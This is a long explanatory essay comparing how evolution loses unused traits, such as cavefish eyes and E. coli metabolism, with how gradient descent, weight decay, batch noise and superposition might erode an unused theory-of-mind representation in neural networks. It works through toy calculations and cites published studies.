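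The SimpleToM questions are about what somebody else will do, while *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take others' knowledge into account in their own actions. Its 300 tasks place several agents in a simulated house, where each has private information and can send only a few messages. An agent might have to work out that its partner can't see into the kitchen and needs to be told that the bowl is on the table. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone knew everything, so that failures would not simply reflect trouble moving around. At the end of each run, they also asked each agent what the others knew.

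| Average over three runs | Harder tasks: completed | Harder tasks: belief questions | Standard tasks: completed | Standard tasks: belief questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-Pro | 6.7% | 63.3% | 39.2% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 44.2% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

On the harder half, none of the seven models tested completed any task in all three runs. But the researchers generated those tasks mostly from examples on which current models had failed to act. This builds low completion rates into the comparison, which weakens the evidence that models know what their partners know and can't act on it. On the standard tasks, the gap disappeared for GPT-5.4 and reversed for Gemini-Pro, which completed more tasks than it answered belief questions. This can happen because good coordination doesn't always require an explicit account of what a partner knows. Riemer and colleagues argue more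 generally that an agent can adapt perfectly to another without containing a separate model of it.

These results mean that a test of persistence would have to measure both how a network answers questions about beliefs and how it cooperates. A researcher who measured only the answers could conclude that the network had kept its model of other minds, while one who measured only cooperation could conclude that the same network had lost it. The test would also have to include the network from before the training in question, since many networks show a gap between the two measures anyway.

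*Agentic Large Language Models* lists three explanations for the gap: the capacity is missing, it is present but not used spontaneously, or the representation is present but not connected to the choice of action. The book leans towards the second for at least some failures, and suggests that models may use their knowledge only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. In support, it cites studies in which models tended to treat a character's true belief as false when the story resembled a classic false-belief task.

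To tell an idle capacity from an inert representation, researchers would have to intervene while the model is performing the activity. While a model plays a cooperative game such as Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards but their own, they could find its representation of what a partner knows, change it, and see whether the model plays differently. No one appears to have done this.

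## Why evolution tends to lose unused capacities

Fish that colonise dark caves often lose their eyes, and some birds have lost the power of flight. People who expect a network to lose models of other minds that it doesn't use are generalising from cases like these. For living things, the argument has four premises:

1. The organism no longer uses the capacity, so having it makes no difference to survival or reproduction.
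2. Something wears the capacity away. Either it is costly to keep, or random mutations damage the genes behind it.
3. The organism can lose the capacity without harming others that it still uses.
4. Enough time passes.

If all four conditions hold, the capacity will disappear. Biologists have found cases in which one of them fails, and in many of those the capacity has lasted.

### Relaxed selection and the routes to loss

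Biologists speak of relaxed selection when an environmental change weakens or removes a source of selection that used to maintain a trait. Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *Relaxed selection in the wild*, point out that other sources of selection usually remain. A plant that spreads to a region without its old herbivores no longer needs defences against them, but its tannins may also deter the herbivores that live there. It is therefore hard to establish that a trait is unused, though easy to assume it.

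A trait that really has become useless can disappear in three ways.

- **Selection against cost:** Individuals without the trait do better because it uses energy or gets in the way. Some mosquitoes resist insecticide by making an altered nerve enzyme, which also works less well in the nervous system. Where nobody sprays, resistant mosquitoes are often at a disadvantage.
- **Neutral decay:** Mutations damage the genes behind the trait, and the damage accumulates because individuals with broken copies do just as well as the rest.
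- **Side effects:** Selection for some other trait favours a genetic change that happens to damage the unused one. In Mexican cavefish, stronger signalling by a gene called sonic hedgehog produces more taste buds and also kills cells in the developing lens. If extra taste buds help the fish find food in the dark, blindness may be a by-product. Biologists call this antagonistic pleiotropy, pleiotropy being the influence of one gene on several traits.

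Neutral decay is easy to overlook. One might think that a trait will stay as it is if there is no selection pressure against it. But selection was what kept the genes in working order, by removing damaged copies, and mutation continues after that selection stops. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Fossil genes reveal how life sheds form and function* describes disused yeast genes that are "full of holes" because mutations have deleted many of their DNA bases. (Plain gradient descent has no obvious counterpart to this process, since a weight with a slope of zero stays where it is.)

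Unused capacities disappear faster when they reduce fitness. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) describes a comparison that separates this effect from the effect of disuse. Some insects and other arthropods have switched to reproducing without sex, so neither males nor females need their mating behaviour any more. The behaviour probably reduces fitness in females. It is neutral in males, because any males that still appear leave few or no offspring whatever they do. Mating behaviour lasts much longer in the males.

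### How small a cost is enough

Keeping an unused capacity can take energy. *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, can turn itself into a tough, dormant spore, using genes that make up about 5 per cent of its genome. A population that never needs spores typically leaves these genes switched off, so the only energy they still use is what it takes to copy them at each cell division. In *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026) calculated whether selection could act on the small amount of energy saved by losing this DNA. They compared how often energy-saving deletions and neutral changes to single DNA letters would spread through a whole population.

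deletions / neutral changes = [2Ns / (1 − e^(−2Ns))] × (U_del / U_sub)

Here N is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that contribute to later generations, and s is the advantage a deletion gives its carriers. U_del and U_sub are the rates of the two kinds of mutation, 1.2 and 3.35 per ten billion DNA letters per generation.

With no advantage, the bracket equals 1 and the ratio is 0.36, so neutral changes dominate. The ratio passes 1 when 2Ns reaches about 2.6. In an effective population of 100 million, that takes an advantage of only 13 parts in a billion, while a population of 10,000 would need one 10,000 times larger. Karakoç and colleagues estimate that deleting about 1,000 letters, the length of a typical gene, saves these bacteria enough energy to pass the threshold. This is a prediction from energy budgets, and nobody watched the genes disappear. But it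 does show that a large population can lose a capacity over a cost far too small to measure in any one individual. (The nearest counterpart in a neural network is weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.)

### How fast neutral decay works

Suppose an unused gene has no effect on survival or reproduction, and mutations break it at a rate of one in a million per generation. In a population of N individuals with one copy each, N/1,000,000 newly broken copies appear per generation. A broken copy is no better or worse than any other, so the chance that its descendants eventually replace all the others is 1/N. Multiplying the two gives the rate at which the population loses the gene, which is one in a million per generation regardless of N.

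probability that the gene is still intact after t generations = exp(−t / 1,000,000)

The half-life is 1,000,000 × ln 2, or about 693,000 generations. If a capacity needs 100 such genes and fails if any one of them breaks, the rates add up to one in 10,000, and the half-life falls to about 6,930 generations.

| Generations without use | Capacity that needs 1 gene | Capacity that needs 100 genes |
| --- | --- | --- |
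| 1,000 | 99.9% intact | 90.5% intact |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 36.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.1% | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% | practically 0% |

Complicated capacities are therefore lost fastest when unused, provided that their genes do nothing else. If 99 of the 100 genes also served something the organism still needed, selection would keep those 99 intact, and the half-life would go back to 693,000 generations. The half-life depends on the number of genes that serve only the unused capacity.

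One in a million is a reasonable round number. The rates for *Bacillus* imply about one mutation per two million generations in a gene of 1,000 letters. For mice, *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal* (Chebib, Jonas and colleagues, 2024) reports a rate that comes to about six per million generations, though not every mutation breaks a gene. Chebib, Jonas and colleagues also bred 55 lines of mice for 21 generations, mating brothers with sisters and choosing pairs at random so that selection had little effect. Litter size and the number of surviving young fell by only about 0.2 per cent per generation, and the range of uncertainty included no fall at all.

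The estimated time to lose an ability also depends on what counts as loss. With about 210 genes for making spores, the calculation gives a half-life of roughly 3,300 generations, whereas Karakoç and colleagues cite models in which neutral decay could take up to about 100 million generations to eliminate the ability. The figures probably differ partly because the simple calculation counts the ability as lost when the first gene breaks. At that point the ability no longer works, but nearly all the genes for it are intact, and repairing the broken one would restore it.

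### Eyes in dark caves

Biologists, most famously Darwin, long explained the blindness of cave animals by neutral decay. Recent work on the Mexican tetra, a fish with sighted surface populations and blind cave populations, points more towards selection. In *Selection-driven trait loss in independently evolved cavefish populations*, Moran, Richards and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of 248 fish from 18 caves and eight surface sites, and concluded that surface fish had colonised caves at least twice.

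The researchers looked for selective sweeps, in which a helpful genetic variant spreads quickly and takes the neighbouring DNA with it, leaving a stretch of genome with unusually little variation. They found signs of selection in 21 per cent of the genome in cave populations and 14 per cent in surface populations. Genes involved in eye development and responses to light were more common than expected among those with sweeps only in caves. About 30 per cent of the genes under selection in caves were the same in the two lineages.

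The timing is also evidence against neutral decay. The variants in these sweeps date from about 150,000 to 190,000 generations ago, close to when the fish entered the caves, about 160,000 to 190,000 generations ago. Neutral decay should have produced broken genes at a steady rate ever since. If a given gene had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking each generation, it would still have had about an 84 per cent chance of being intact today.

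This evidence has limits. A population that shrinks to a few individuals also loses variation, which can look like a sweep, although the method allows for past changes in population size. Each cave population had sweeps in 3,730 genes on average, or 14 per cent of the total, so finding any particular eye gene among them means little. A sweep also doesn't show why a variant was favoured. Losing the eye may have saved energy, or it may have been a side effect of a better sense of taste. Moran and colleagues acknowledge that direct selection, side effects and neutral decay are still difficult to separate.

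Neutral decay may still account for the last stage. Cavefish embryos begin to grow eyes and then stop. Lahti and colleagues take this as a sign that an eye below a certain size does the fish almost no harm, so selection no longer acts on what is left. Only random genetic change, which biologists call drift, can then remove it.

### Bacteria that live on glucose

Fossils and genomes offer only indirect evidence of why a capacity disappeared. In a laboratory population, researchers can remove the need for a capacity and watch what happens to it. In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in flasks where glucose is the only sugar. Every day, researchers move one-hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows for six or seven generations. They also regularly freeze samples that they can revive later. The ancestor could grow on many other foods,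 but its descendants have had no obvious need to do so.

Vaughn Cooper, who joined the project as a graduate student, recalls in *The Origins of Specialization* (2014) that a colleague thought it obvious that the bacteria would have lost their unused functions. In 2000, Cooper and Lenski reported results that seemed to support this. They had measured respiration on 95 carbon sources over the first 20,000 generations, and many of the populations had lost the same functions. Side effects of adapting to glucose seemed a better explanation than neutral decay. *E. coli* picks up about one mutation per 1,000 genomes per generation, so a lineage would collect only about 20 neutral mutations in that time, spread over more than 4,000 genes. With so few mutations, twelve populations were unlikely to lose the same functions by chance.

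Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, overturned that reading by measuring growth directly, mostly on foods for which the earlier respiration test had shown widespread losses. They changed the method because the respiration test, when they repeated it, showed a decline even on glucose, the one food on which the bacteria had certainly improved. They also made use of the fact that about half of the populations had lost part of their DNA repair system and mutated roughly 100 times faster than the others.

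The table shows how many combinations of strain and food there were in which the evolved bacteria grew faster or slower than their ancestor. Two of its four pairs of numbers come from subtracting one group from the published totals.

| | After 20,000 generations: faster / slower | After 50,000 generations: faster / slower |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal mutation rate | 118 / 58 | 80 / 52 |
| High mutation rate | 47 / 41 | 39 / 115 |

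After 50,000 generations without these foods, bacteria with a normal mutation rate had improved at growing on them more often than they had worsened. Widespread loss appeared only in the fast-mutating populations, and only late. Neutral decay predicts this pattern, because a mutation rate 100 times higher cuts the half-life of the single gene in the earlier example from 693,000 generations to 6,930. Side effects of adapting to glucose should have harmed both groups about equally, since both had adapted about equally well.

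Selection did remove some functions. All 12 populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on, and mutants without it were 1 to 2 per cent fitter on glucose. Leiby and Marx note that being sure of the cause in any other case would require testing the mutations one by one.

By 20,000 generations, the bacteria had improved most consistently on acetate. Nobody had added acetate to the flasks, but the cells excrete it themselves, so the ability to grow on it was useful all along. Similarly, a language model trained mostly on programming problems still has some use for modeling other minds if those problems occasionally include a confused user.

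Second, Leiby and Marx suspected that many mutations had made proteins unstable rather than destroying them, and that these proteins might work again at lower temperatures. In the fast-mutating strains, they found 61 cases where growth on a food had stopped completely at the usual 37°C. Growth returned in 35 of them at 30°C, so a researcher who tested only at 37°C would have recorded all 61 abilities as gone.

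### Capacities that share their machinery

*E. coli* can grow with or without oxygen, and Lenski's flasks always contain it. If any unused ability decayed over 50,000 generations, growth without oxygen should have, at least in the fast-mutating populations. Grant, Maddamsetti and Lenski tested this in *Maintenance of Metabolic Plasticity Despite Relaxed Selection in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* by making evolved bacteria compete against their ancestor in oxygen-free flasks. The evolved bacteria had lost none of their fitness there, and some had improved. The researchers left out three of the 12 populations at 50,000 generations because the competition test doesn't work reliably on them.

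Mutations were accumulating in the unused genes even though the ability itself persisted. In the fast-mutating populations, genes that are more active without oxygen had gained 836 mutations, or 2.4 per gene, compared with 1.5 per gene for those more active with oxygen.

Grant and colleagues suggest that growth with oxygen and growth without it overlap too much to separate. Life without oxygen evolved more than two billion years before life with it, and the newer metabolism may have been built on the older one. Selection for growth with oxygen would then preserve much of what growth without it requires. Lahti and colleagues had named this effect buttressing pleiotropy and said that nobody had yet demonstrated it directly in a natural population. They thought it especially likely for behaviour, because perception and cognition use the same nerves and hormones for many purposes.

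Sharing can also speed up a loss, as it may have done with the cavefish's taste buds and lenses. Predicting what will happen to an unused capacity requires knowing what it shares with the capacities still in use and whether improving those helps or harms it. The same uncertainty applies to a network whose weights serve several tasks.

### Behaviours that outlast their use

Behaviours often survive longer than the body parts that go with them. Rayner and colleagues collected many examples, including these:

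| Animal | What changed | What remained | What changed in the body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California ground squirrel | No predatory snakes for 70,000 to 300,000 years | Recognising snakes and throwing sand at them | Much less resistance to venom |
| Village weaver (a bird) on Hispaniola | No cuckoos for at least 100 to 200 years | Rejecting foreign eggs | Loss of the distinctive egg colouring that makes foreign eggs easy to spot |
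| Hawaiian field cricket | A parasitic fly now finds males by their song | Singing movements of the wings, for at least 50 generations | Loss of the wing structures that make the sound |

The review gives three main reasons why unused behaviours can persist. First, many behaviours occur only in response to a particular trigger. A squirrel that never meets a snake is barely harmed by keeping its ability to react to one, whereas an animal with armour has to grow it whether or not a predator is near. Second, behaviours share nerve circuits. The cells that drive a cricket's singing movements are closely integrated with other behaviours, so a mutation that disrupted them would probably harm those too. Third, once a body part has gone, the behaviour that relied on it may no longer matter enough for selection to remove it. For example, a silent cricket doesn't attract the fly even if it still moves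 its wings.

Assuming one generation a year, the neutral-decay calculation gives a rough estimate for the squirrels. If recognising snakes required 100 genes that did nothing else, the ability would have about a one in 1,100 chance of surviving 70,000 years. So either it has few genes of its own or something else has maintained it, such as the need to watch for other predators. Arctic ground squirrels have lived without snakes for about three million years and, as Lahti and colleagues report, no longer recognise them as predators. Over that period, even a single unprotected gene would have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving.

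Rayner and colleagues also describe a case of revival. Males of one North American cricket species don't sing the long-range song that their relatives use to attract mates. When researchers gave these males chemicals that activate the relevant nerve circuits, the crickets made the wing movements for that song. Watching their normal behavior alone would have suggested that they had lost the ability.

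The pattern has exceptions, and nobody has tested it quantitatively across species. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases that someone found striking enough to publish. Studies of behaviours that persist despite reducing fitness also tend to cover fewer than 100 generations, which may be too few for selection to remove them. Biologists also can't always tell whether a behaviour is useless. For example, some proposed that baleen whales migrate only because their ancestors did, but later work suggests that migration saves them energy.

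A behaviour can become rare quickly even if it appears only in response to a trigger. For example, some water fleas change how they respond to light when they detect chemicals from fish. Researchers revived dormant water fleas from sediments of different ages and found this change in six of ten lines from a period with many fish, but in only one of ten from ten years later. Perhaps sensitivity to the chemicals reduces survival or reproduction even when it doesn't trigger the behaviour.

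### Social abilities

Few known cases involve abilities for dealing with other members of the same species. Trinidadian guppies swim in schools, which protects them from predators but makes it harder to defend food. Researchers moved some to a stream with few predators. After 16 years, or about 50 generations, laboratory tests showed no reduction in schooling. In another population, defences against predators declined after about 100 generations.

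Socially parasitic ants are a closer comparison. They live in the nests of related species and rely on their hosts to raise their young, so they no longer need much of the social behaviour that an ordinary colony depends on. They have lost genes for smell receptors, which ants need to communicate. Rayner and colleagues interpret this as a loss of the sensory input that triggers social behaviour, which may not have affected the machinery that produces it. The ants could therefore partly retain the ability but lack the cue for it.

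An all-female species of katydid, a relative of crickets, shows the opposite pattern. These females reproduce without males. They can still hear, probably because hearing is useful for other things, but they show little or no tendency to approach the song of males from a closely related species. An experimenter who tested only their hearing would miss the loss of this response.

These cases are evidence about schooling, smell and courtship. None shows that an animal represented what another believed, let alone later lost the ability, so applying them to models of other minds requires extrapolation. Still, an ability to work out what others believe would probably rely on memory and prediction that an animal needs anyway, and the animal would use it only when others were around. The ground squirrel and cricket cases suggest that abilities with these features can last a long time, even under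 natural selection.

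## What gradient descent does to a representation the output no longer needs

Whether evolution removes an unused capacity depends on how much the capacity reduces fitness, on mutation, on what it shares with other capacities, and on time. Training has counterparts to all four, but most are weaker, and some depend on settings that vary widely between training runs.

### Cost, and the missing genome

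A bacterium that loses a useless gene no longer spends energy copying it. A network saves nothing comparable by losing a circuit, meaning a set of weights that together carry out some computation. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into another 1,000 has a million weights, and the computer does a million multiplications per input even if most of the weights are zero. (This describes dense networks. Some language models run only part of their weights on each token, but a part that never runs costs no computation there either.)

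*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post about what kinds of algorithm training produces, bases its argument on this fixed budget. The designers set the number of steps, the number of multiplications and the amount of memory before training, which only determines how the network uses them. An idle circuit does take up memory that could serve another purpose. That should matter mainly when a network is short of capacity, as with the smaller of Ravichander and colleagues' letter-matching networks.

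Natural selection also works with far less storage than gradient descent. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that all the information natural selection accumulated about building humans had to fit into 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, and that each feature of the brain had to come from a handful of genes. Gradient descent adjusts the weights directly. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models they discuss, has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about 810 gigabytes, more than 1,000 times as much as the genome.

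This genome bottleneck could either remove unused capacities or preserve them. Tight storage favours short instructions, and so the loss of useless ones, but it also makes abilities share genes, which can protect the unused ones. A network is under less of both pressures, although Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent still has some bias towards simple solutions. A reader of the post on inner search also thought it overstated how much the bottleneck explains about human thinking. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that evolution and gradient descent differ, but uses the differences to argue that evolution is a poor guide to the dangers of AI.

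The size of each change may matter more here than the size of the genome. A single mutation can delete a whole gene, whereas gradient descent moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It therefore dismantles a circuit only if those small changes happen to lead to the circuit's removal, or if another part of the training rule shrinks the weights.

### Two weights and an irrelevant signal

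The smallest network with both an encoder and a readout has one weight of each kind. Let x be how much faster or slower than average the cook's partner is. The encoder weight u turns x into the activity ux, and the readout weight v passes this on, adding uvx to the output. Now suppose that partners still vary but the correct output no longer depends on x. Whatever the circuit adds is then an error. With the usual squared-error loss, its average cost is

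loss = ½u²v²s²

where s² is the average of x². The slopes are

slope for u = uv²s²

slope for v = u²vs²

If the training steps are very small, the weights move downhill almost continuously, and gradient flow is the idealised version of this. Under gradient flow, u² and v² both fall at the rate 2u²v²s², so u² − v² stays constant.

The loss reaches zero as soon as one of the two weights does, and the weight that started out smaller gets there first. With s² = 1, the numbers are:

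| Time (steps × learning rate) | Start at u = 2, v = 1 | Start at u = 1, v = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | u = 1.86, v = 0.69 | u = 0.69, v = 1.86 |
| 0.5 | u = 1.74, v = 0.19 | u = 0.19, v = 1.74 |
| 1 | u = 1.73, v = 0.04 | u = 0.04, v = 1.73 |
| Limit | u = 1.73, v = 0 | u = 0, v = 1.73 |

In the middle column, the output stops depending on the partner's speed, but a probe could still read the speed from the activity, so the representation has become inert. In the right-hand column, the speed disappears from the activity, although the readout remains. If both weights start at 1, they shrink together at a slowing rate, to 0.58 at time 1, 0.22 at time 10 and 0.07 at time 100.

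A cook that works alone is in a different position. It has no partner, so x is always zero, s² is zero and both slopes vanish. Plain gradient descent would leave this circuit exactly as it was, readout included, however long the solo training lasted. An irrelevant signal gives training something to suppress, whereas an absent one doesn't. (This holds only as long as the two weights do nothing else.)

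What remains also determines how quickly the capacity can return. Suppose the signal becomes useful again and the circuit should add exactly x to the output, which requires uv = 1. Starting from u = 1.73 and v = 0, gradient flow brings uv to 0.5 in 0.23 units of time. Starting with both weights at 0.01, it takes 4.6 units, about 20 times as long. If both weights start at exactly zero, they never change, because each slope has the other weight as a factor. In this tiny network, an intact readout speeds up relearning as much as an intact encoder does. In a language model, losing the encoder would probably slow relearning more, because working out a character's belief took Llama-3-70B-Instruct several stages spread over dozens of layers.

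### How far the two-weight result extends

Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved a general version in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*. For any hidden neuron in a network built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, gradient flow conserves the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) extends this kind of law to a broader family of models. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) shows that linear and ReLU networks have no independent conservation laws beyond those already known.

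These conservation laws preserve less than the example suggests. They fix only one quantity per neuron, so if a neuron carries several signals, its encoder weights for the partner's speed can shrink while its other weights grow. No other conservation law preserves a particular signal. Networks also usually start training with small weights, so, as Du and colleagues explain, the conserved difference starts near zero and stays there. A typical neuron is therefore closer to the case where both weights fade than to the case where a strong encoder survives.

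Real training also breaks the laws. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) worked out how they change under weight decay, random noise, finite step sizes and momentum (a rule that carries part of each step over into the next). The paper tested its predictions on large image-recognition networks, including one with 12,751 combinations of weights whose changes during training it could calculate.

Language models usually train with a variant of gradient descent called Adam, which scales each weight's step according to the typical size of its recent slopes. Roughly, Adam moves every weight by the same amount at each step. If u starts at 2 and v at 1, both fall by 1, so the readout again reaches zero, leaving the encoder at 1 instead of 1.73. What happens next depends on the settings, because Adam magnifies very small slopes and may keep shrinking the encoder.

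### Weight decay and the time it needs

Nothing so far removes a weight that has no slope. Weight decay does. It adds a term to the training rule:

new weight = old weight − η × slope − η × λ × old weight

Here η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. (Adam replaces the slope with its rescaled version.) If the slope is zero, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, and the weight halves after about

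ln 2 / (ηλ) steps.

Weight decay acts like a small penalty on keeping an unused representation. It also resembles the neutral decay of an unused gene, except that it happens at a steady rate rather than through random mutations.

Whether gradient descent has time to change an unused representation much depends on the stage of training. Touvron, Martin and colleagues published the training settings for Meta's Llama 2 models in 2023. The smallest model was pretrained for 500,000 steps (2 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million). Its reinforcement learning took 200 to 400 rounds of eight steps each, or 1,600 to 3,200 steps in total.

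| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | 0.0003, falling to 0.00003 | 0.000001 |
| Decay | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Half-life of a weight with no slope | 23,000 steps at first | 6.9 million steps |
| Length of the stage | 500,000 steps | at most 3,200 steps |
| What is left at the end | 0.03% | 99.97% |

Pretraining therefore lasts long enough to wipe out any weight that the loss doesn't maintain. The reinforcement learning would have had to run about 2,000 times longer to halve such a weight, and a run 100 times longer would have shrunk it by only 3 per cent. If the computer stored the weights in a low-precision format with ordinary rounding, the decay at this learning rate would have no effect, because each step changes a weight by only one ten-millionth of its value.

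Llama 2 is an old model, and the companies behind today's most capable models mostly don't publish these settings. DeepSeek's 2024 report on its V3 model lists the same decay of 0.1 for pretraining and a highest learning rate of 0.00022, which give a half-life of about 32,000 steps. If post-training still uses learning rates anywhere near Llama 2's, weight decay can't remove a model of other minds at that stage, so something else in the new training would have to overwrite it.

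Occasional use is often enough to resist decay. Let a weight w do its job perfectly when it equals 1, and let a fraction f of the training examples need it. The loss is then ½f(w − 1)², and under plain gradient descent the pull of the loss balances the decay at

w = f / (f + λ).

With λ = 0.01, a weight that matters in every example settles at 0.99. If one programming problem in 50 involved a confused user, a weight used for belief tracking would matter in one example out of 50 and settle at 0.67. A weight that matters in one example out of 10,000 settles at about 0.01.

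### When a shrinking signal disappears

Without noise, shrinking a weight does not erase the signal it carries, even if the weight falls to a thousandth of its original size. If the activity is 0.001 for a fast partner and −0.001 for a slow one, a probe or any later layer can still distinguish the two by using a larger weight.

Real activity does contain noise, some of it from other signals that pass through the same neurons. Suppose the encoder from the two-weight example starts at 1.73, fast and slow partners give x = 1 and x = −1, and the activity also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best possible probe then scores as follows:

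| Half-lives of decay | Encoder weight | Probe accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.73 | practically 100% |
| 5 | 0.054 | practically 100% |
| 7 | 0.014 | 91% |
| 8 | 0.007 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 57% |

At Llama 2's highest learning rate in pretraining, the weight would halve every 23,000 steps. The probe's accuracy would show no noticeable change for the first 115,000 steps and would be close to chance after 230,000. Someone who measured accuracy only at the beginning and the end might conclude that the network had suddenly dropped the signal, even though the weight had been shrinking at the same rate throughout.

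Two features of large networks affect when this happens. Many networks rescale the activity between layers, so a signal becomes harder to read only if it shrinks relative to the rest of the activity. Rounding, however, can erase a weak signal when it is added to a much larger number. The number format bfloat16, common in training, keeps about eight binary digits, so adding something smaller than about 1/500 of a number leaves that number unchanged.

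### What takes the place of mutation

Nothing in a network mutates by default, but training still involves some randomness. Each step uses a small batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent), and the slopes on one batch differ from the average slopes over all the data.

Its effect on the two-weight example takes only a line of algebra. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product uv on the current batch. The slope for u is then gv and the slope for v is gu, and after one step

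new u² − new v² = (u² − v²)(1 − η²g²).

Each step with a small learning rate multiplies the supposedly conserved quantity by slightly less than 1, unless g is zero. Even after v reaches zero and the circuit no longer affects the output, g still contains any error the rest of the network makes. On any one batch, this error correlates slightly with the partner's speed by chance. The surviving encoder therefore keeps shrinking as long as partners vary and the network makes errors, and it stops shrinking if the network makes none.

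Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) derived this result for a much wider class of networks in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. In their simulations, the difference u² − v² stayed constant without noise, decayed to zero with batch noise, and grew without limit when they added independent random noise to the weights. Mutation is more like independent random noise than batch noise, whose structure pushes the weights towards balance. An earlier paper, *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020), also found that the imbalance between layers disappears at a rate proportional to the variance of the noise.

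How long this takes depends on the square of the learning rate. If g² averages 1, the half-life of u² − v² is 69 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, which is common for image networks, but 7.7 million steps at 0.0003. Weight decay at Llama 2's pretraining settings is more than 300 times faster than the latter. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) concludes that noise makes the final solution independent of the starting point, on which it would otherwise depend strongly. This describes where training eventually settles, and a language model trained at a low learning rate may stop long before that.

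### Drift

Noise can also move a representation without weakening it. Neuroscientists call it representational drift when the activity that represents something changes over time but performance stays the same. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) identifies inputs that a network has learned to ignore as one cause of drift.

In the simplest experiment, a network learned to summarise 50 input numbers in 30, keeping the 30 directions in which the inputs varied most. Training then continued long after performance had levelled off. The network's representation of the relevant inputs slowly rotated, and it rotated faster when the ignored inputs varied more or had more dimensions. Most examples mix relevant and ignored components, and this mixture pushes the weights slightly off their solution. An example with only one kind of component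 would have changed nothing. The same dependence on ignored inputs appeared in three other kinds of network, two of them trained by stochastic gradient descent.

Such drift is harmless while a representation is in use, because the loss keeps the readout aligned with it, but nothing would maintain that alignment for a disused representation. If the shared code turned by 60 degrees while the old readout stayed fixed, the readout would pick up half the signal, and at 90 degrees it would pick up none. The capacity would then have stopped working, even though a newly fitted probe could read the information just as well as before. This is an inference from studies of networks much simpler than a language model, and those studies did not test a disused readout. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) gives a reason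 to take the inference seriously, since it found that an input's representation drifts more slowly the more often the input appears in training.

### Collapse into simpler networks

A neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero receives no gradient from the loss, so it stays at zero for the rest of training. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. Chen, Kunin and colleagues showed in *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) that batch noise can draw a network into such states, even when this increases the training loss.

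The mechanism is easiest to see with a number that a coin toss multiplies by either 1.5 or 0.5. Its average stays the same, but one toss of each kind leaves it at 0.75, and after 50 of each it is below one millionth. Near zero, the noise in a neuron's weights works in this way, because its size is proportional to the weights themselves. The loss can counteract the shrinkage if the neuron is useful enough. For a single neuron with one input x and a target y containing random errors of size ζ, the noise wins if

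½ηζ² > |Σxy| / Σx².

(The formula omits a factor for the neuron's response near zero.) The right-hand side measures how well the input predicts the target. It is zero for an irrelevant signal, so any amount of noise will keep the weights near zero once they are there. The formula also implies that noise can eliminate signals that are useful but weak.

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two standard image-recognition networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They counted a neuron as vanished if its weights were below 10 per cent of the largest in its layer, and two neurons as identical if their weights differed by less than 10 per cent. After training, many layers contained large groups of nearly identical neurons, and higher learning rates generally left fewer independent ones. In another experiment, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but the number of independent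 neurons kept falling while training continued at a high learning rate.

These experiments didn't identify what the lost neurons had represented. When two neurons become identical, the network may have lost a spare copy without losing any information. Chen and colleagues left transformers out of their analysis for simplicity, although they expect much of the theory to apply to them. They also found that connections that skip layers, which transformers also have, make the conditions for collapse stricter. Larger batches, which should reduce noise, didn't have a simple effect.

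Their theory also implies that when the learning rate drops, some of the signals that noise had suppressed begin to grow again, and the closer a signal had come to zero, the longer it takes to return. Two networks that both fail a test for some capacity might therefore differ greatly in how soon they could relearn it.

### Competition for shared neurons

Unlike the two-weight circuit, most circuits in language models share their weights with other circuits. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied sharing in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using tiny networks that compressed a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstructed the list. When each feature was rarely active, the networks stored more features than they had numbers, which is called superposition. Two numbers could hold five features, each represented by a direction pointing to a different corner of a pentagon. Each feature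 then interfered a little with its neighbours. When features were active often, the interference caused too much error, and the networks kept only the most important features.

If one of the five features stops being useful, the other four could spread out to right angles and no longer interfere with their neighbours. The loss would then favour pushing the fifth one out. Suppose the encoder gives the useless signal a strength b, and a readout for something useful picks up a fraction c of it. The interference costs ½c²b²s², the slope for b is c²bs², and b halves every

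ln 2 / (ηc²s²) steps.

At a learning rate of 0.001 with s² = 1, that is 2,800 steps for an overlap of 0.5 and 69,000 steps for an overlap of 0.1. The calculation holds everything else fixed, but in practice the network could also reduce interference by turning the two directions away from each other, which would preserve the signal.

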